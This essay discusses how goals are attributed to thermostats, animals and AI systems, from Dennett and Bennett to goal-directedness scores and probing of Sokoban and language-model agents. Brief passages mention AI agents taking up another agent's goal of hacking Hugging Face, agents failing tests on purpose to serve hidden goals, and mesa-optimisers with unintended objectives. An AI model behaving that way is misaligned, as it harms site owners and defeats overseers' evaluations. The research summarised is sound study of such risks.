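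No real unit could cool a room by 296 degrees. If each of the original units could change the temperature by at most 30 degrees, the heating would reach its limit first when it was 5 °C outside, and the room would settle at 18.2 °C. At 35 °C outside, the cooling would reach its limit first, and the room would settle at 21.9 °C. At 20 °C outside, both units would run at full power and cancel each other out, leaving the room at 20 °C. If the outside temperature then rose to 21 °C, the room would also warm to 21 °C. The conflict therefore produces a stable compromise only while neither unit is at full power.

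### Collective control

The sociologist Kent McClelland applied Powers's theory to social life, where people often act on the same thing at once. IAPCT's *PPC Vol 3* (2023), part of a book on perceptual control theory, cites his 2020 account of a form of infrastructure that depends on collective control and on the stability other people's control produces. The book's chapter on the subject uses the name "Giant Virtual Controller", which would suit the imaginary unit set to 21 °C.

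Language is an everyday example. The newsletter Closed Loop (1993), in a discussion to which McClelland contributed, treats correct grammar as a standard that people adopt because it makes communication easier. Someone who adopts a different standard has trouble communicating with everyone else. Speakers can therefore keep a rule stable by trying to be understood, even if none of them is trying to preserve the language.

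The speakers' standards agree here, whereas the people in the shared room want different temperatures. Agreement greatly reduces the effort involved. If both units are set to 20 °C and it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 19.96 °C, and the units together supply 15 degrees of heating instead of hundreds of degrees of heating and cooling that mostly cancel out.

Agreement also makes a group hard to resist. Busseniers (2015), in *Is external control important for internal control?*, summarises a 1994 paper in which McClelland argued that social power is alignment. When many people pursue the same goal, it is difficult for anyone to do something different, and no one person holds the power. Suppose a third person brings in a unit with a gain of 50 and sets it to 15 °C. The first two units oppose it without anyone ordering them to, so the room cools by only about half a degree, to 19.4 °C,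 although the new unit is cooling by 221 degrees.

### Who controls the shared room?

When the settings are 18 and 22, neither unit can bring the room to its own target, so neither fully controls the temperature in Dennett's sense. Each person still has some influence. For example, raising the lower setting from 18 to 20 would warm the room by half a degree. The person who wants 18 °C could get it by setting their dial to about 6, if the other person left theirs alone. If the other person then raised their dial to a little over 27, the room would reach 22 °C, with both units working more than five times as hard as at the start.

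*When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) distinguishes a control system from a nail, which can also hold something in place, because a control system uses energy to keep a variable at its reference value. By this criterion, the pair of units does not seem to be the controller. It uses energy, but no reference signal in the room corresponds to 21 °C.

It seems most accurate to say that the units together regulate the temperature, each person partly controls it, and nobody has the purpose of keeping it at 20.96 °C. This case is still very different from the zebras, because both people have a temperature in mind and the room would not stay near 21 °C if they had not chosen their settings. An outcome can therefore depend on aims that people represent even when nobody represents the outcome itself.

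The people could also turn the compromise into a shared purpose. If they noticed that the room was always about 21 °C and found that acceptable, they could switch off one unit and set the other to 21 °C. With 5 °C outside, the room would stay almost exactly as warm, with about 16 degrees of heating instead of 312 degrees of heating and 296 of cooling.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

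In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), the management theorist Stafford Beer introduced the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. By this standard, the purpose of the two units is to keep the room near 21 °C, or perhaps to waste electricity, regardless of what the two people wanted.

The maxim is useful when an organisation's stated aims are poor evidence of how it works. If a company claims to value safety but its factory injures workers every month, the record is a better guide to next month's injuries than the claim. Beer also applied the maxim, humorously, to his local train. It was noisy and had no smoking carriage, so he concluded that its purpose was to prevent him from working or smoking. He took such examples to show that an observer attributes a purpose to a system.

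Taken literally, the maxim erases the difference between aims and side effects. A heating system warms a house, uses fuel and clicks when it switches on, but most people would say its purpose is only to warm the house. The maxim also cannot account for a purpose that is never achieved. The astronomers who spent years looking for the planet Vulcan were trying to find it, even though they never did.

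One can often tell an aim from a side effect without asking anyone what they intended. The heater produces more heat if someone opens a window, but it does not click louder if someone muffles its click. Similarly, the managers of the dangerous factory might hire more staff or repair machines whenever production fell, but they would do nothing to raise injuries if those fell by chance. The injuries may show that the managers care too little about safety, and may justify blaming them, but they are not the factory's aim.

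## Attributing goals from behaviour alone

We call warmth a heater's aim, and its click a side effect, only because of what the heater does when someone interferes with it. Dennett based a general account of the mind on this kind of reasoning. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as designed, and so expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial. From the intentional stance, they attribute beliefs and desires to it and assume that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate its next move from its circuits or its code. But they can assume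 that it wants to win and can see the threat, and so predict that it won't give up its queen for a pawn. Dennett does not require that anything inside the program represent winning.

Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats too. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) spells out the explanation this allows: the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 °F, wanted it to be at 65 °F and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Dennett accepts such descriptions but thinks that only things with great internal complexity are intentional systems "of any interest".

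According to Bennett, Dennett believes there is a fact about whether something's behaviour shows the right kind of pattern, so goals don't depend only on the observer. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but the behaviour determines whether it works. If one person bets all winter that a heater wants the room at 20 °C, and another bets that it wants 15 °C, who wins will depend on how the heater behaves, whatever either of them would prefer.

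The pattern of behaviour may not settle every detail of the attribution. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe an American vending machine that accepts quarters. If its owners move it to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas, which have the same weight and size. The machine works just as before, but a quarter now counts as a false coin, only because of the intentions of its designers, owners and users. Dennett and Bennett agree that if no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, no hidden fact makes one of them correct.

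### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett supports Dennett's approach but thinks it needs a rule about when to use it. Every movement an animal makes presumably has a chemical explanation, which is deeper and applies more widely than an explanation in terms of wants. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, argues that a goal is worth attributing only if it brings together a class of episodes that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. He later called this the unity condition. If one mechanism, or perhaps two or three, can cover the same cases, he prefers the mechanistic explanation.

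Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The movement usually brings food, but a link between one stimulus and one response explains every case. Another animal finds food by sight, smell and sound, and gets it by digging, climbing or chasing. These episodes have little in common except that the animal does something likely to bring it food. By attributing a desire for food to this second animal, an observer can make predictions they otherwise couldn't, such as that it will go after a rabbit somehow.

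Bennett also explains how to test an attribution. If an animal makes a certain movement whenever it smells a leopard, and the movement usually takes it to safety, one should change the circumstances so that the animal sometimes gets other evidence of a leopard and sometimes needs a different movement to escape. If it still avoids leopards, either at once or after a chance to learn, this supports the attribution. It doesn't matter whether the original response was inborn or learned.

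A thermostat fails this test. One generalisation covers everything it does: its switch closes when the sensor's signal falls below the dial's. Frost on the window has no effect on it unless the sensor also gets cold. If someone disconnects the heater and leaves an electric blanket plugged in nearby, the thermostat still closes the same switch, though this no longer heats the room. A person who regulates a room's temperature by opening a window can respond to a draught, a thermometer or a shivering guest, and can fetch a jumper if the window is stuck. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, but allows that some things don't meet it at all.

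The bacterium *E. coli* probably fails the unity condition as well, since one rule about how many of its receptors are occupied explains most of its runs and tumbles. The condition is therefore stricter than Fulda's account of agency. It still doesn't require a represented goal, because an animal that behaved flexibly enough would pass, whatever went on inside it. However, learning how an animal works inside can count against attributing a goal to it, if a simple mechanism turns out to explain all its behaviour.

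The condition is only as clear as the idea of a single mechanism. The complete code of a chess program is, in a sense, one rule that assigns a move to each position. Bennett would presumably say that such a long rule does not usefully unify the moves, but then the comparison also depends on how simple the rival explanations are.

### Turning the stance into a score

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure. They use utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it optimises that function.

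In the simplest example, a mouse is equally likely to have cheese on its left or its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and takes one step. Its assumed utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

A mouse could want cheese and be bad at getting it, so the hypothesis has to allow for different levels of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids any further assumptions about the mouse. In this example, the predicted probability of a step towards the cheese is

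e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how strongly utility governs the choice. If β is 0, the prediction is 50%, as for a coin toss. If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, the prediction is 80%.

The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse actually did. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the average logarithm is

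0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference between the two is the mouse's score, 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A prediction of 90% would have beaten the coin toss by only 0.15 nats, because the penalty would have been larger each time the mouse went the wrong way.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
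|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The odd-looking result in the last row arises because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable from its effect on the cheese as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

In tasks with many decisions, the scores add up. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes pushed it off course. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 for the goal the agent had been given when that goal was a single square, and 18.9 when it covered four squares. More ways of behaving lead to a larger goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

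The researchers also used a computer to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. With the four-square goal, this raised the score to 35.4, because the agent headed for the nearest squares and a narrower goal predicted its path better.

The score gives a reason to choose between goals that both fit the behaviour. If an observer could attribute either of two temperature ranges to a thermostat as its goal, the narrower range better predicts when the heater will switch on. In the simulated world, however, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the goal for which the behaviour was optimal, so an engineer who used the score to find out what the agent was built to do would get the wrong answer.

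### What a high score leaves open

Three mice might reach the cheese every time. One remembers where cheese usually is and plans a route, another turns by reflex towards the stronger smell, and an experimenter steers the third through a device on its collar. Each scores 0.69, so the measure doesn't distinguish a mouse that represents cheese from one that does not, or from one whose goal is only in the experimenter's mind.

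A thermostat can also score 0.69. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always switches the heater correctly. The hypothesis that it prefers 20 °C then predicts every decision. The thermostat gets the maximum score here but fails Bennett's condition because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal hypothesis with chance, while Bennett compares it with the best mechanistic explanation. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier measure by Orseau and others that is closer to Bennett's, since it estimates how likely a system is to be an agent and not "just a device".

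The score can't always distinguish ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. If the mouse's step affects its hunger only by getting it the cheese, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards cheese as towards relief from hunger. Researchers therefore don't have to follow an agent into the distant future to find evidence of a goal. But a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the agent pursues it for its own sake.

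*Math for AI safety* (2026) considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, although goals and beliefs have yet to be precisely defined. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal supplied by another AI agent, which was to hack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A good prediction of the break-in would not have revealed whether the agents wanted to break in only to obtain something else. If they did, blocking one route might have led them to look for it elsewhere.

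Some tests for AI systems describe behaviour in words that suggest more than behaviour can establish. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They define intentionality as a profile of behaviour, so they need not claim to detect representations. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), in its account of their test, describes the lowest level of purpose as "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." This description combines two separate claims. A system could contain a representation of a goal that had no effect on its reactions, and the Watt governor holds an engine's speed steady without representing the desired speed.

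### Separating willingness from ability

A poor result can come from lack of ability or lack of effort, and the mouse's score doesn't distinguish them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal, and measure it by

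(actual result − random result)/(best result with the same abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were inaccurate, so repeated measurements helped. With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm if it measured as well as it can, but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

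To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build these towers while some of its actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

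They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once.

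The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues made a tower collapse and recorded whether the models rebuilt it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap, and longer conversations did not explain it. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking matters mainly as evidence that the measure captures something stable.

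The method also handles some failed attempts that were a problem for the older behavioural tests. A model that measures badly may build a poor tower and still score 1 if it does as well as it can. But this works only because the experimenters chose the goal and stated it in the instructions, so they did not have to infer it from a failed attempt, as someone watching a cat at an empty mousehole must.

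"Willingness" is an interpretation of the gap in performance. A model might measure too little because it did not understand how the parts of the task fitted together, although its written reasoning nearly always suggested that it did. It might also have another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish tasks promptly. The score doesn't show whether a model that stops measuring early is half-hearted about the tower or determined to finish quickly.

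### Predicting an agent in new surroundings

The stance is most useful when it predicts what a system will do in circumstances where nobody has observed it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far such prediction is possible under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the agent always does what it expects to be best, that observers know what it is trying to maximise, and that its world model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its original surroundings. Observers don't know the rest of the world model.

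Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its original setting, 2 in 5 patients recover with treatment A and 3 in 5 with treatment B, so it recommends B. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them a blood pressure that only 2 in 5 patients had before. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit all the earlier data on blood pressure and recovery equally well. The following numbers of patients would recover according to their equations.

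| Treatment | Without the second drug | With it, on the first world model | With it, on the second world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An AI with the first world model will keep recommending B, while one with the second will switch to A. The two have the same goal and have behaved identically so far, so nobody can tell from their behaviour which treatment either will recommend.

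Prediction becomes possible if the new circumstances were common in the old data. Suppose 90% of earlier patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. With B, 80% of all patients had that blood pressure and recovered, compared with 20% with A. Even if the drug made the remaining 10% all recover with A and none recover with B, B would still have the higher recovery rate, at 80% to A's 30%. Any AI whose world model fitted these data would recommend B.

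Bellot and colleagues proved that if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision it might make. They also showed that one can't tell from behaviour whether an AI intends to be fair, in the sense that it expects a person would get the same result if they belonged to a different group.

These results don't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that a general agent's choices reveal its world model. The medical AI has only one goal, so its choices reveal much less about any world model it has.

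The limits are worse if the goal is also unknown. Perhaps the AI has learned to pursue something that usually accompanies recovery, such as a good result on a blood test. Without an assumption about how that goal relates to recovery, we can't infer anything about the AI's decisions in new circumstances. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing language models with animals. We can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from what it does, because we can safely assume that it wants to eat. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that language models meet the strong assumptions this requires.

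### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

The philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard object to the measurements themselves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, change the mouse example in three ways:

- There is no cheese. Every way of walking about is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random can't be told apart from looking for it.
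- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so here too there is no difference between optimal and random behaviour.
- A black hole takes the cheese's place. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up inside, so every path is optimal.

They conclude from the first case that the definition is too permissive, since it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues proved in the original paper that a system always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. If every way of behaving has the same expected utility, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts only random choice. That is no more accurate than guessing, so the missing cheese and the stone both score 0.

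Rajcic and Søgaard know of this result but object that 0 is also the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards cheese. This objection seems weak, because a score of 0 means that none of them is goal-directed towards cheese, even if no behaviour could score higher.

They think the reply may not cover the black hole, because the mouse's decisions affect its path. MacDermott and colleagues state the result for cases where nothing the mouse does can influence what the utility depends on. But the proof requires only that all behaviours have the same expected utility. This is also true of the black hole if the utility depends only on ending up inside, so the score is again 0. The score could be higher if the utility also depended on the side from which the mouse fell in, but that would be a different goal.

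The method of Everitt and colleagues does slightly worse with the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might avoid these problems because it takes ability into account. The actual, random and best results are all the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

The missing cheese is a more serious problem if the mouse really is looking for cheese. Like the astronomers who searched for Vulcan, the mouse then has a goal that its behaviour cannot reach, and a score of 0 does not reflect this. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the goal is absent. So the example better illustrates a goal that the measure fails to detect than one that it wrongly attributes.

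### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger objection about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat now or something to keep for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If there is a second mouse, each may act on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They also doubt that researchers can avoid these problems by looking for goals in a system's internal states. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a model fits a system.

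The score does depend on choices the researcher makes, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because the researcher can assign a high utility to whatever it does. The score may be misleadingly low if the researcher does not measure the outcome that the agent pursues. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if an early difference takes them into different surroundings.

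But a measurement that depends on such choices can still be objective once someone has made them. Bill's degree of control over his darts depended on the standard of success, but it was not a matter of opinion once someone had chosen a standard. Similarly, any two people who measure the 80% mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese will get 0.19. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar reply to the general worry that attributing goals is mere interpretation, arguing that the interpretation is explicit and the measure is relative to the candidate goals.

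This reply rebuts the claim that the scores are subjective. It doesn't show that each system has one true goal, but Dennett never claimed that. Experiments can still help answer some of the questions about the mouse. If someone replaces the cheese with bread, or offers the mouse cheese when it has just eaten, some candidate goals will predict its behaviour better than others. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every possible test, Dennett and Bennett would say that nothing remains to be discovered. Someone who thinks goals are representations would say that one of the two may still be the mouse's real goal, and would want to look inside the mouse to find out.

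Rajcic and Søgaard think the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to run realistic simulations with many agents and observe features such as persistence, without attributing mental states. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that a single score would miss. But an agent persists only in relation to some outcome, so whoever runs the simulation must still decide which outcomes to watch.

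## Looking for represented goals inside artificial agents

Choosing which outcomes to watch is not enough to identify an agent's goal if agents with different goals behave alike in every test. Suppose a company trains two delivery robots in offices where the charging dock is always next to a red door. One robot learns to head for the dock and the other for the door. While the dock stays by the door, both take the same routes and return to them after the same detours. Testers could tell the robots apart by moving the dock, but only if they thought the door might be the goal.

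*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, points out that a capable agent with an unwanted goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, because doing so serves that goal. Many researchers therefore examine the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. In a neural network, these states are numbers called activations, which researchers can record and change.

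### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A learning algorithm, which the paper calls the base optimiser, fits this definition because it searches for network settings that do well on the programmers' objective. If the trained network also searches using an objective represented within it, the network is a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the programmers', so the base optimiser's safety properties may not carry over to it.

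A system can reliably reach an outcome without meeting this definition. On an office floor of 5 by 5 squares with the dock in one corner, a robot could store an arrow for each of the other 24 squares and follow whichever arrow it is on. It reaches the dock from any square, though it has no entry for the dock and never compares two routes. A second robot stores the dock's position, works out several routes and takes the shortest. The two behave identically until someone moves the dock to the opposite corner. An engineer can then redirect the second robot by changing one stored position, but has to change every arrow to redirect the first.

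The definition requires both a search and a represented objective, but a system can represent an objective without searching. A third robot might store the dock's position and turn towards it without considering alternatives. It would not be an optimiser in the 2019 sense, but it would still have a stored target that someone could change. So failing to find search inside a network does not show that the network represents no goal.

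### What training can give a system

Training a system does not necessarily give it goals, according to Butlin (2022) in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Butlin started from Dretske's theory of how learning gives an internal state control over behaviour. By this standard, a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light is on is an agent, but so is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives a picture, assigns a probability to each category, receives the correct label and adjusts itself. It develops an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and makes it answer "panda". Butlin thinks AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but does not pursue a goal.

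AlexNet's training is called supervised learning. The feedback gives the right answer, and no answer affects which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward, its actions affect what it encounters next, and success depends on a whole series of actions. Butlin's main example is a network that learned to play Atari video games by estimating how much reward would eventually follow each action. After every action, it moves its estimate towards

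R + γQ′,

where R is the reward it has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the best action now available, and γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10 points, and γ is 0.9. The system's estimates all start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its new value. On the first run, the estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5, while the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. On the second run, opening the door leads to a state with an estimate of 5, so the door's estimate moves halfway towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and becomes 2.25. The system is now inclined to open the door because of what followed when it did so before. Butlin argues that learning of this kind gives a system goals, while supervised learning gives it only functions.

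This seems a sensible way to separate the game player from the classifier, but it does not require the system to represent an outcome. The estimated future reward of 2.25 would be the same if the door led to a cake worth 10 points. The training history also does not always identify the goal. The two delivery robots could have received the same rewards in the same offices, and one would still head for the dock and the other for the red door. Someone would have to examine the robots' internal workings to tell them apart without moving the dock.

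### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze with no loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

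The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest grids. Density mattered even more, with accuracy falling from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes.

The researchers then rotated, reflected, or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against the idea that the model had merely learned to favour one direction or one part of the grid, though a small bias could have gone undetected.

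Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

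Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions. The instructions for these grids also explained that keys open doors, which could have had a similar effect. The 75% is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of moves on the grids without a door were non-optimal, and some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance. The preference for the path with the key is better evidence that the model is drawn to keys. But it could be drawn to a key without having the goal of getting it, just as a driver can slow down to look at an accident without having set out to see one.

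### What the probes recovered

The researchers trained probes, which are small models that predict a chosen piece of information from another model's activations. They recorded the model's activations at three layers, or stages of processing, both just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square and predicted what was there. Repeating this for every square produced a map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it.

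The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, got 39.1% on those grids, so the information was probably not in a form that a weighted sum could recover. The maps nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but often marked its neighbours too. The single most likely square was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids. The same was true of the agent's position. The maps showed walls much less reliably.

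An imprecise map could explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Decoding the map has an advantage over purely behavioural tests, because an agent that heads for the wrong square may be heading for the goal's location on its own map.

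The evidence for this is still weaker than the figure suggests. Random wrong moves would also fit an inaccurate map some of the time, so the 57.9% needs to be compared with the rate for random moves. More importantly, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the real one, so the model evidently had information that the probes missed. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but it was bound to, because more moves then count as correct.

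The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves at once. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, against 25% for guessing. For the next five moves together, activations from before reasoning gave better results than those from after it, with 7.3% accuracy against about 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is an easy baseline to beat here, because paths often continue in a straight line. The probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

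### Why a decodable location is not yet a goal

The probes show that someone can estimate the goal's location from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information in the same form, or at all. Similarly, a doctor can often estimate a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that estimate.

Arghal and colleagues tested this by copying the model's activations from one run into another to see whether it would switch moves. Each pair of runs used two 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best on both. The model never switched in 456 attempts when they copied a single layer. It did switch when they copied every layer at once, but only when they copied at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. In a control where the same move was best on both grids, copying left the move unchanged all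 144 times.

The model may store the location in several layers and rely on the unchanged copies, so the failures don't show that the location goes unused. The successes also show little, because replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and we already knew it would respond to that. The researchers describe the causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open problem.

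Even if the model did use its representation of a location, that representation might not be a goal. Someone who knows where the dentist's surgery is may use that knowledge to go there, avoid it or give a friend directions. In Shea's terms, the knowledge is descriptive, while a goal requires a directive representation, which presents the place as one to reach. On these grids the agent always had to reach the goal square, so no probe could distinguish a descriptive representation of that square from a directive one.

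One could distinguish a represented goal from a record of the marked square's location by keeping the grid the same and telling the model on different runs to reach the square, avoid it or ignore it. A state that only recorded the location should stay the same. Another state would be a much better candidate for a represented goal if it changed with the instruction and if editing it directly turned approach into avoidance.

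### Changing the plans of a game-playing network

Researchers have had more success changing behaviour by intervening on the internals of smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into the wrong corner may be stuck for good. The networks in these studies were trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

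In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Both kinds of probe did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone, so they were not simply solving the puzzle themselves. Joined, the predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. If the network had to wait before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

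The researchers then designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the relevant direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For the agent's own path, 90% to 99% of attempts succeeded, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar strength. For the path of a box, 56% to 81% succeeded, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

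This is good evidence that the network represents a plan and that the plan affects what it does, which is the kind of evidence the intervention test for causes requires. But the experiment changed only the route. The boxes ended up on the targets either way, so the experiment did not show that anything inside the network represented boxes on targets as the outcome to bring about.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing for a target. They used probes for several features of the network's plan, then edited the activations and counted how often the network's action changed to match the edit. The F1 score in the table penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect probe would score 100.

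| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Edits that changed the action to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe predicted the next box better than it predicted the agent's direction, yet editing the next-box feature had even less effect. The next target, the most goal-like item in the table, was the hardest to predict, and editing it had the least effect. Judging by probe scores alone would have overestimated how much three of these four features mattered, at least in the form the probes found. The low figures may partly reflect clumsy edits, since the researchers changed one square and left conflicting information on others.

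When researchers stopped imposing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This kind of recovery leads people to attribute goals to animals, but here it happened to an internal plan. The recovery suggests that something other than the current plan determines which plans the network settles on. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

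### How the network builds a plan

In a later study of the mechanism, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. The network has sets of numbers called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. Other channels do the same for the remaining directions or for the agent's own moves.

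The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets, then extends them one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

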